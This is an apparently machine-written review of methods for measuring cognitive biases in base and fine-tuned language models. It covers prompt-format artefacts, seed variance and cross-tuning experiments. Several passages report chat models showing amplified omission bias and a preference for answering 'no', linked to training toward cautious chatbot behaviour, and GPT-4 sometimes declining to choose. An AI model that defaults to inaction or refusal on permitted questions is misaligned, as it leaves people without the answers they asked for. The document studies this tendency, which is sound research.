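This correction can't remove a preference for whichever option comes last, because the baseline prompt contains no list of options and so can't measure that preference. Even after the correction, the original GPT-3 base model, davinci, almost always chose the last option in one of Itzhak and colleagues' tests.

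### Preferences for an option's position or label

That test measured the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles (the target). Itzhak and colleagues used every order of the options, so a model that always chose the last one would pick the target in half of the neutral questions, which had two options, and in a third of the biasing questions, which had three. Its bias score would be 1/3 − 1/2, or about −0.17. A habit of picking the last option is therefore enough to explain davinci's two scores, −0.15 and −0.17, which look like a reversed human bias.

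Answer labels can also affect a model's choice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They averaged these probabilities over the possible orders of the answers, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. If a question has k options, a model with no preference for a letter should choose "A" with probability 1/k on average, so they measured the preference as P("A") − 1/k. Every model had a substantial preference for or against "A". The preference was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in chat models as in base models.

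After averaging over the orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. In the original order, larger models had seemed to give more varied answers than smaller ones, but averaging removed that trend. When the survey asks people their sex, they split about evenly, while most answer "no" when it asks whether they have given birth in the past year. The base models split almost evenly on both questions. Chat models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's, which were the closest to the census, were nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

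Averaging over orders is still right, but an even result can be misleading. A model that always answers "A" will appear balanced once each option has been "A" equally often. In a test with two options, it will choose the certain $3,000 half the time in both versions of the question and get a bias score of zero. The researcher can check for this by counting how often the model chooses the same content after the options swap places.

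The moral dilemmas show how a model's preference for a label can be mistaken for a value. Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's earlier study with a Llama 2 chat model and 50,000 scenarios, labelling the two options in each "Case 1" and "Case 2". Like Takemoto, they found apparent preferences for saving older people, men and people of higher status. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

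The scenarios were partly the cause. In the original data, the car in Case 1 spared the older group 6,385 times and the younger group 2,071 times. A bias towards the label "Case 1" would therefore make a model seem to favour older people, while a bias towards "Case 2" would make it seem to favour the young. Oh and Demberg generated a new set in which each group was equally likely to appear in either case. With this set, an instruction-tuned OLMo model chose Case 2 in 99% of scenarios, and a version that also had preference training did so in 96%. Most of the two models' measured moral preferences were close to zero.

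All the models that Oh and Demberg tested were chat models, so post-training does not remove this sensitivity to how the prompt is written. Changing only the labels changed 53% of the answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 20% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. The larger model gave the same answer across all 16 versions of the prompt in only about 13% of scenarios. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reliably reason about moral dilemmas. The results at least show that a single version of the prompt is not enough to measure a model's moral preferences.

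### When a base model may not be attempting the task

Better prompts and scoring leave a harder problem unsolved. Chan and colleagues argue that researchers often have no good reason to treat a base model's output as an attempt at the right answer. Because pretraining text includes worked examples of mistakes, a base model might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. It might also treat "C" as part of a new question asking whether the answer was true or false. Common scoring programs record the "C" as the model's answer and ignore everything after it.

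Chan and colleagues call this ambiguity the instruction-following confound. A wrong answer might mean that the model lacks an ability, or that it was doing something other than answering. They compare it to judging a tumour classifier by how well it predicts patients' gender. If its gender predictions were worse for older patients, that would not show that a classifier trained to predict gender would have the same weakness. For the same reason, they say, an error in a base model is not evidence that its chat version will make the same error.

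They tested the idea with two forms of argument. Both begin with the premise that if Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. The valid form adds that Ann had lunch, so it follows that Sam made dinner. The invalid form adds that Sam made dinner. It doesn't follow that Ann had lunch, because Sam may have made dinner for some other reason.

A model could complete both arguments without any logic, using two mechanisms that earlier research had found in language models. The first picks out the name that has appeared only once, and the second copies the words that followed that name earlier in the text. Together they produce "Sam made dinner" in the valid form and "Ann had lunch" in the invalid form.

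Chan and colleagues combined 20 pairs of names with 380 pairs of activities to make 7,600 valid arguments, then made an invalid counterpart for each. They gave the arguments to 13 base models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt stopped after "Therefore", and the model supplied the most likely continuation. Most models completed most of the valid arguments and most of the invalid ones with the sentence that the copying pattern predicts.

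A few models did so less often, notably the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which followed the pattern much less on the invalid arguments. When Chan and colleagues read the outputs of such models, they found irrelevant conclusions and slightly garbled versions of the expected sentence, with the wrong tense or parts of the two activities mixed together, so the Gemma model's lower rate did not come from detecting the fallacy.

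The experiment is good evidence that a valid conclusion from a base model need not come from valid reasoning. It is weaker evidence about what the models were doing instead, because Chan and colleagues did not look inside these 13 models to confirm that the copying mechanisms were responsible. The prompts also contained only an unfinished argument, with no question or instruction. A person who commits this common fallacy would produce the same sentences, so the results can't distinguish bad reasoning from no attempt to reason. The experiment included no chat models, so it can't show whether post-training would make a model treat the two forms differently.

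Chan and colleagues consider three objections:

- **Base models have already learned from instructions.** Chan and colleagues accept that developers often mix instruction data into pretraining. They reply that pretraining text still includes faulty reasoning that nobody has tried to remove, while developers select post-training data for good answers and mark them with a chat template. This is convincing for DeepSeek-V3-Base, which often doesn't answer a bare question. It is less convincing for the Qwen2.5 base models, which always do. How serious the confound is depends on the model, and the answering rate gives some indication.
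- **Researchers can steer a base model.** They can change its internal activity while it runs so that it follows instructions, or even writes long chains of reasoning. Chan and colleagues regard this as a possible way to control the confound, provided the researcher shows that it works. But steering also changes what the researcher is testing. If the steering signal came from a chat model, for example, it might bring some of that model's biases with it.
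- **Base models' scores help to predict their scores after post-training.** Chan and colleagues agree that this makes the scores useful to developers. It doesn't tell a researcher how much of a later improvement came from better reasoning and how much from following instructions more reliably.

They recommend that research on reasoning concentrate on chat models, but someone who wants to know where a behaviour came from needs the base model for comparison. The confound also matters less for some conclusions than for others. Suppose a base model becomes more likely to choose the $3,000 when the money is certain, and irrelevant changes to the wording have no such effect. The model has then learned something that produces the certainty effect, even if it wasn't trying to make a good choice. A score near zero is much harder to interpret, because the model may have no bias or may not have responded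 to the question.

### Checks before calling a base model unbiased

**An easy question in the same format can show whether a model handles the format.** Oh and Demberg replaced the dilemma with a choice between killing a group of people and sparing them. The Llama 3.1 chat model with 70 billion parameters chose correctly more than 97% of the time, whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Its unstable answers to the dilemmas therefore did not come from a general failure to follow the format. The Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters was right 91% of the time with the "Case" labels but only 53% with the letters, where guessing would give 50%. Its answers to dilemmas labelled with letters are therefore weak evidence about its values. For the certainty effect, a suitable easy question would offer a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of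 $2,000.

A model can answer an easy question correctly by doing the usual task, without following the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates task competence from instruction following by giving small models instructions that conflict with the usual aim of a familiar task. The researcher could likewise ask for the worse of the two offers. A model that still picks the $3,000 may be able to identify the better offer, but it isn't following the instruction.

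Researchers can check whether a model's answers change with the content of the question, and only with the content. The model's choice should change when the prizes or the odds change enough, but not when the options swap places. As another control, Tjuatja and colleagues added typing errors that don't affect people's survey answers. Each of their nine models changed its answers significantly in response to at least some of these errors. When the errors significantly affected both a Llama 2 base model and its chat version, the effect was larger in the chat model in 23 out of 29 cases. If typing errors change the answers as much as the biasing wording does, the researcher hasn't shown that either model has the bias.

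**The score needs room to move in both directions.** If a model already chooses the target 98% of the time in the neutral version, its bias score can't be higher than 0.02, because the biasing version can raise that rate only to 100%. This happened to Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, in one of Itzhak and colleagues' decoy tests. It chose the more expensive product in nearly 100% of the neutral questions, so a decoy could hardly increase that preference, and the score came out at −0.18. Similarly, if a model almost never chooses the target in the neutral version, its score can hardly fall below zero. Changing the prizes or prices until the neutral rate is closer to 50% gives the score room to rise or fall.

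The researcher should repeat the test in several formats. A reasonable set would include the bare question, a plain question-and-answer layout and a few neutral worked examples, each with the options in every order and more than one set of labels. The researcher should choose the formats before seeing any bias scores, and test the chat model in the same formats as well as in its own template. If the base model passes the easy question in a format and still has a bias score near zero, that is evidence that it lacks the bias. If it fails the easy question, that format can't show whether it has the bias.

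## Measuring a bias before and after fine-tuning

*Instructed to Bias*, by Itzhak and colleagues, is still a good example of how to measure a bias before and after fine-tuning, although it was published when GPT-4 was new and none of the models it tested is current. It applies one score to three different biases, tests the changes as well as the scores, and includes enough detail for a reader to see where the comparison is weak.

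### Three biases, with one question each

For each bias, Itzhak and colleagues wrote three to seven templates and filled them with many combinations of prices, prizes or objects. This gave them a neutral set of questions and a biasing set that added the feature that misleads people.

The decoy questions ask the model to choose a product. In a neutral question, one phone costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, while another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. Either choice is reasonable. The biasing version adds a third phone, the decoy. It could cost about $440 and have a rating of 60, which makes it worse than the $350 phone but still higher in quality than the $130 phone. The decoy gives no reason to change one's mind about the other two, but people who see it choose the $350 phone (the target) more often. In other questions the decoy resembles the cheaper product, so there are two decoy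 scores.

The certainty-effect questions are variations on the choice between $3,000 and a chance of winning $4,000. The target is the smaller prize, which is certain in the biasing version and has a 25% chance in the neutral one. There are 504 biasing and 336 neutral questions, with prizes between $2,400 and $5,000.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. One of the biasing questions contains this argument: all diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be other kinds of gem. The neutral version has the same form but uses invented words, so the model can judge it only by its logic: all zint are thade, and some thade are snaff things, so some zint are snaff things.

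### The scores before and after

The bias score for each of the three biases is the rate of target choices in the biasing questions minus the rate in the neutral ones. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people.

For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the scores use only arguments in which belief and logic agree. The "valid" score is how much more often a model accepts valid arguments when their conclusions are believable than when they contain invented words. The "invalid" score is how much more often it rejects invalid arguments when their conclusions are unbelievable than when they contain invented words. The argument about diamonds illustrates the bias well, but neither score includes it because belief and logic conflict in it. A model that merely reasoned better with familiar words would also get positive scores.

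These are the main results. An asterisk marks a score that differs significantly from zero, and a dagger marks an average over products where only some of the products' scores differ significantly from zero.

| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheap target | Certainty | Belief, valid | Belief, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | −0.15* | −0.17* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002 | −0.13* | −0.08* | 0.24* | 0.19* | 0.55* |
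| text-davinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08† | 0.67* | 0.21* | 0.65* |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15* | 0.09* | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18* | 0.20* | 0.17* | 0.50* | 0.39* |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05* | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24† | −0.03† | 0.29* | 0.26* | 0.31* |

The certainty and belief scores are higher in every fine-tuned model than in the base model listed above it. The decoy scores are less regular, and Flan-T5's is negative because it almost always preferred expensive products in the neutral questions. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning introduces or amplifies these biases.

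### Why the change needs its own test

The asterisks show whether each score differs from zero. They don't show whether fine-tuning changed the score. For that, Itzhak and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that health researchers use to evaluate policies:

change = score of the fine-tuned model − score of the base model

Each score is a difference between two rates, so the change in score combines the uncertainty of four rates. For the certainty effect, Mistral's change of 0.29 − 0.03 = 0.26 was significant. The T5 family's change of 0.17 − 0.09 = 0.08 was not, although both of its scores differed significantly from zero.

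A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If we assume that both models choose the target about half the time and that the questions are independent, the standard error of one score is √(0.25/504 + 0.25/336), or about 0.035. T5's score is 2.6 standard errors from zero and Flan-T5's is 4.8. But the standard error of the change is √2 × 0.035, or about 0.05, so a change of 0.08 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of about two.

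The opposite mistake is to conclude that a bias has appeared because only the second score has an asterisk. On valid arguments, davinci scored 0.00 and text-davinci-002 scored 0.19 with an asterisk, but the change was not significant. The other two changes that were not significant were between the same two models on the expensive decoy target and between the Mistral models on the cheap decoy target.

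A bias score can change significantly because fine-tuning removed an unrelated habit. Between davinci and text-davinci-003, the score for the cheap decoy target rose by 0.25, from −0.17 to 0.08. But davinci almost always chose the last option, which is enough to produce a score of −0.17. Losing that habit could therefore account for about two-thirds of the rise, without any increase in a human-like response to decoys. Itzhak and colleagues did find that text-davinci-003 responded to the content of the options. In the real-estate questions, its score for the cheap target grew as the gap between the two prices widened, which a preference for one position would not explain.

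### How much of the conclusion survives

The GPT-3 results are the most striking, but they come from the least controlled comparison. OpenAI made both text-davinci models from code-davinci-002, so they differ from davinci in pretraining too. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that the models may differ in more than instruction tuning, and they base their claim that instruction tuning alone can create biases on T5 and Mistral, whose fine-tuned versions have a clearer history. Because the T5 change in the certainty effect was not significant, the evidence on that bias comes from only one pair of models, Mistral and Mistral-Instruct.

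With neutral worked examples in the prompt, the Mistral base model's certainty score rose to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that the chat model scored without examples. The size of the gap when both models receive examples is unclear, because the chat model's score also rose with examples, and Itzhak and colleagues plotted that rise without printing its size. The result does show that pretraining had already given Mistral the capacity for the certainty effect, and that a few examples about unrelated choices were enough to bring it out without instruction tuning.

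Examples also changed the scores of fine-tuned models. Adding one example to the prompt lowered text-davinci-003's certainty score from 0.67 to 0.43, a drop as large as the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002. Without an example, GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose. With one, it scored 0.20 for certainty and 0.38 for the expensive decoy target. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's base model, so these scores can't show where its biases came from.

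The evidence is stronger for belief bias. In both the T5 and Mistral families, both belief scores rose significantly with fine-tuning, and the base models' scores stayed low when they received examples. But the base models could have scored near zero because they were guessing. Among the GPT-3 models, the more accurate ones had higher belief scores, as one would expect if the base model wasn't doing the task. Higher accuracy doesn't always come with more bias, though, since GPT-4 judged 84% of the arguments correctly and its belief scores of 0.07 and 0.49 were lower than those of both text-davinci models. Examples also lowered Mistral-Instruct's belief scores considerably, which narrowed the gap between it and its base model.

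Base and chat models can be scored the same way when answers are short, although Itzhak and colleagues regard the difference in scoring (probabilities for base models, generated text for chat models) as unavoidable. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* scored both kinds of model by the probabilities of the answer letters. It also counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without the misleading cue, so a model could not appear unbiased by getting everything wrong.

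Fine-tuned models clearly showed these biases more strongly under the conditions of the main test. It is less certain whether instruction tuning created them, and the authors leave open whether the biases begin in pretraining. Some of the authors later investigated this by fine-tuning different base models on the same data.

### Two biases in moral decisions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people before asking where the models' biases came from. In their first study, four chat models and a representative US sample of 285 people answered 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025) identifies the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. Thirteen dilemmas set cost-benefit reasoning against a moral rule, and nine set self-interest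 against the common good.

The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, which is a preference for whichever option requires doing nothing. A second study, with 474 people, found the same bias and also found that most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" whichever choice "no" stood for. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

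A single question can't distinguish these two biases. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates them with a roommate who needs help when you have an important call. This table extends the example to four questions:

| Situation | Question | "No" means | Answer from omission bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are already on the call | Do you leave the call to help? | Staying on the call | No |
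| You are already on the call | Do you stay on the call? | Leaving to help | Yes |
| You are with your roommate before the call | Do you go to the call? | Staying to help | No |
| You are with your roommate before the call | Do you stay and help? | Going to the call | Yes |

A model with a pure yes–no bias would answer "no" four times, contradicting itself in both situations. A model with a pure omission bias would alternate between "no" and "yes". If a researcher asked only the first and third questions, the two models would give identical answers.

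When the researchers reversed the wording of the everyday dilemmas, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models, 404 Media reports. Omission bias also affected how altruistic the models appeared. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, so they would have looked almost perfectly altruistic in a test where altruism never required action.

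The yes–no bias was less general. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, a 2024 preprint of the same work, reported the preference for "no" in every model except GPT-4o.

### Comparing Llama 3.1 before and after chat training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat model showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the base model and Centaur showed neither.

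Centaur was trained to answer questions like these dilemmas, and it also showed neither bias. Including it makes the comparison more informative than one between only a base model and a chat model, where the base model might have seemed unbiased because it wasn't answering the dilemmas. Learning to answer questions probably doesn't, by itself, make a model prefer inaction or the word "no", so something more specific to chat training was probably responsible. Centaur's lack of omission bias is still puzzling, because people have some, and a model that imitated them perfectly should show a little of it.

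Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. This is plausible, because a rater might well prefer a cautious answer to one that recommends breaking a rule. But the comparison doesn't test the explanation directly, because it includes only the start and end of chat training, and preference training is just one part of that process. It also covers only one model family. Cheung and colleagues are appropriately careful, writing of "some evidence" that fine-tuning induces the biases.

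### Separating omission bias from guessing and from saying "no"

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, provide a way to check whether a model that seems unbiased is only guessing. They considered 13 moral dilemmas too few for reliable estimates, and built 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend can end the suffering of a badly injured deer. The first question asks whether you will have your friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and you are asked whether you will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live answers "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count "no" to both questions as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias.

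They tested eight chat models. The table shows four of them, with the rates that a coin toss would produce:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 50% |

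Qwen3.5 was more consistent than a coin toss and seldom answered "yes" to both, so it wasn't answering at random, even though its rate in the first column is much like a coin toss's. Reporting all three rates for a base model would show whether it had a stable preference or was guessing.

As the roommate table shows, "no" means doing nothing in both versions in each pair, so a model biased towards answering "no" gets the same score as one biased towards inaction. The results therefore can't separate the two parts of the bias that Cheung and colleagues distinguish. The measured rate of omission bias also depends on the choice of scenarios. Lee and colleagues kept those on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed, and the rate on these averaged about 30%, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all the valid scenarios.

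The preference for "no" may have several causes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the human tendency to agree with survey questions and found that they leaned towards "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. When the English questions offered "yes" and "no" instead of neutral letters, the number of answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. This suggests that the models are biased towards the word itself.

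Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated bias toward the word "yes" or "no" from the effects of the word's position and meaning in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The method uses the usual comparison between "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", scored from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to 1 for a model that always answers "yes". Huang measured this score once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. The average of the two scores is the bias toward the word, and half their difference is the effect of its position.

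Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. Huang's breakdown implies a score of about −0.49 when "no" came first. The effect of the word is therefore (−0.91 − 0.49)/2 = −0.70, towards "no", and the effect of position is (−0.91 + 0.49)/2 = −0.21, towards the option printed last. To test whether the word effect came from meaning, Huang replaced the words with letters and varied which letter stood for the affirmative answer. Sonnet 4.5 then showed almost no preference for affirming or denying.

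GPT-5.6-Luna had the reverse pattern. Its yes–no score was −0.08 with reasoning turned off, but when it answered with letters, it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative answer, whatever the question proposed. A test that used only "yes" and "no" would have missed the largest effect in this model. In a comparison of base and chat models, a yes–no score near zero is therefore weak evidence against bias, and two models with the same score may have different biases.

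Reasoning before answering also has an effect, moving Sonnet 4.5's ordinary score 0.70 closer to zero. Comparing a chat model that reasons with a base model that answers immediately therefore measures the effects of both reasoning and training.

The models in Huang's study gave about 1.35 million answers, but Huang treats the dilemmas as the sample when calculating confidence intervals, and no comparison has more than 18 dilemmas. Repeating a dilemma many times measures a model's answer to it more precisely, but doesn't show how the model would answer others. Similarly, the 840 certainty-effect questions from *Instructed to Bias* came from three main templates, so the rough standard errors above are probably too small.

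### Following a bias through the stages of post-training

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Huang tested a base model, so their results can't confirm that chat training causes these biases in newer models. Researchers could test this with three base models listed by Laubrock, whose developers have released a checkpoint after every stage of post-training: the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5.

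*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a related bias, a preference for harmless options, through the training stages of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1. In plain text, the chat model's preference stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning, rose sharply after DPO and did not change with reinforcement learning. The Think version of OLMo 3, which writes out its reasoning, went through the same sequence of stages, but its preference stayed near the base model's level.

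The preference data probably explains the difference. The pairs used for the chat model ranked how an assistant behaved, while those for the Think version contrasted strong and weak reasoning. DPO alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to produce the bias. This fits Maier's view that the bias comes from judgements about good chatbot behaviour, though preferring harmless options is not the same as preferring to do nothing, since in some dilemmas the harmless choice is to act.

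Other biases can increase during fine-tuning. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports that the total proportion of bias in Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters was already 35.8% after instruction tuning, then rose to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

The training stages after instruction tuning seem to matter little for choices between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh prizes and risks, to the choices of Olmo 3 models after each post-training stage. Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning changed the fitted values systematically. When the questions stated the odds, the 7-billion-parameter chat and Think models already differed after instruction tuning.

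This is at odds with the suggestion in *Instructed to Bias* that reinforcement learning could explain why the certainty score rose from 0.24 in text-davinci-002 to 0.67 in text-davinci-003. Those two models had the same base model, but OpenAI did not publish enough about their training to show what else had changed between them. The Olmo 3 results don't rule out the explanation, since the models, training data and measure were all different. But they make it risky to treat a larger certainty effect as a general result of reinforcement learning.

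## Separating the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether fine-tuning created a bias or exposed one. Mistral's certainty-effect score rose with fine-tuning, but it would have risen the same way whether the examples taught the model the bias or only taught it to answer questions, which let an existing bias show.

Fine-tuning on different data would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model learned the bias from the original examples, unrelated examples should not produce it, but if fine-tuning only exposed a bias the model already had, almost any examples of an assistant answering questions should be enough.

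Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran such a test on a different bias, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue. In the chat template, the model then followed cues at least as often as a Tülu 3 model instruction-tuned from the same base on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code instead had about the same effect.

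Gupta and colleagues had traced cue-following in Meta's chat model to eight attention heads (components that select which earlier tokens to use). Resetting those heads in the newly tuned models reversed 54% to 73% of the answers that the cue had changed, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. Most of the base models they tested also followed cues when the question came as plain text. For this bias, at least in multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning seems to have exposed a tendency that was already in the base model.

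This changes how to read the earlier finding in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that base models almost never follow cues when given the same prompts as chat models. Four of Gupta and colleagues' six base models rarely gave the right answer in the chat template even without a cue, so cues had few right answers to change.

Other researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from comparing models before and after post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven pairs of base and chat models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. The Qwen2.5 base model was close to neutral about China, while its chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent attribute the bias to post-training in their title, but acknowledge that the base models may have biases that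 their questions do not reveal.

### Crossing two base models with two datasets

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of a model's biases. They distinguished the observed bias in a model's answers from latent bias, a tendency that pretraining leaves in the model. They could not measure latent bias directly, so they changed one possible cause at a time and checked whether the observed biases changed with it.

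They used the first OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, and Google's T5, with 11 billion. Fine-tuning had moved some biases in opposite directions in these two models:

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo fine-tuned | T5 base | T5 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

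These scores alone can't explain the difference, because the developers used different instruction datasets. OLMo was fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which turns more than a thousand language tasks into single instructions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. If the dataset determines a bias, OLMo should resemble T5 when both are fine-tuned on Flan, whereas OLMo should keep its own pattern on either dataset if the base model determines it.

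They trained three copies of each combination with different seeds, making 12 models, and measured 32 biases in each. Thirty came from a benchmark of management decisions with 1,000 test cases per bias, and the other two were the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. One benchmark question asks what share of some testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The biasing version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%, which tends to move people's answers towards that number. A model that answers 50% in the neutral version and 70% in the biasing version gets a score of (70 − 50)/70, or about 0.29.

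To save computing time, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the thin matrices B and A.

### How much a bias changes with the seed

The three copies of each combination differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added weights, yet some bias scores changed a great deal from one seed to another. These are the scores of the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2, beside those of the chat model that OLMo's developers released:

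| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Certainty effect | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Status quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The framing effect (a change of answer when the same facts are worded differently) was positive in all three runs, but status quo bias (a preference for keeping things as they are) changed sign between runs. The models' accuracy hardly changed, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have thought the runs were equivalent.

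This variation is large compared with the usual margin of error. With 1,000 test cases, Itzhak and colleagues treat a score as different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.088. The standard deviation between seeds, however, averages about 0.10 across the 32 biases for OLMo trained on Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 trained on Flan. A score can therefore be statistically significant for one finished model and still be weak evidence about the training recipe that produced it. For example, the released OLMo model has a certainty score of −0.13, but the three new runs gave scores on both sides of zero.

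Mistral's rise of 0.26 could also be due to chance. In the four cross-tuning conditions, the certainty effect had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.08 to 0.16. If Mistral varies about as much, its rise is roughly two standard deviations, so the probability that chance explains it is low but not negligible. A test over questions can't settle this, however many it includes, because all the answers come from one training run.

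The seed's effect also depends on what the researcher measures. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared groups of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters had a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the direction of the effect was much more stable than its size. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured bias in a Llama model's internal activity instead of its answers, and found a standard deviation of only 0.003 over three seeds. This gives some support to Itzhak and colleagues' assumption that chance affects observed biases more than latent ones, though the training data and the biases were different.

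Averaging over seeds reduces the noise. The averaged scores correlated with those of the released models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. In each family, the direction most seeds agreed on matched the released model for a little over 60% of the biases. Three seeds are enough to reveal the problem but give only a rough estimate of any single bias.

### Whether the biases followed the base model or the dataset

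Belief bias on valid arguments gave the clearest result. All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever dataset they had learned from. Other biases were less regular, as these averages over three seeds show:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
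| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

The framing effect also followed the base model. The certainty effect showed a similar pattern, but the results from individual seeds overlapped. In OLMo, the endowment effect, the tendency to value things more because one owns them, depended heavily on the fine-tuning dataset.

To judge all 32 biases together, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a list of 32 coordinates, or a vector, so that models with similar biases lie close together. They then sorted the models into two groups, first by base model and then by dataset, and measured how well each grouping fitted. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its own group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

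silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the grouping is the average over all the models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups. At zero, models are no closer to their own group than to the other, and a negative score means that they are closer to the other group.

Grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, grouping by dataset gave 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. When Itzhak and colleagues shuffled the labels to test for chance, only the grouping by base model scored significantly better. They repeated the analysis with separate scores for individual scenarios, about 6,000 per model. Grouping by base model again scored higher than grouping by dataset (0.066 versus 0.034), but this time both were significant.

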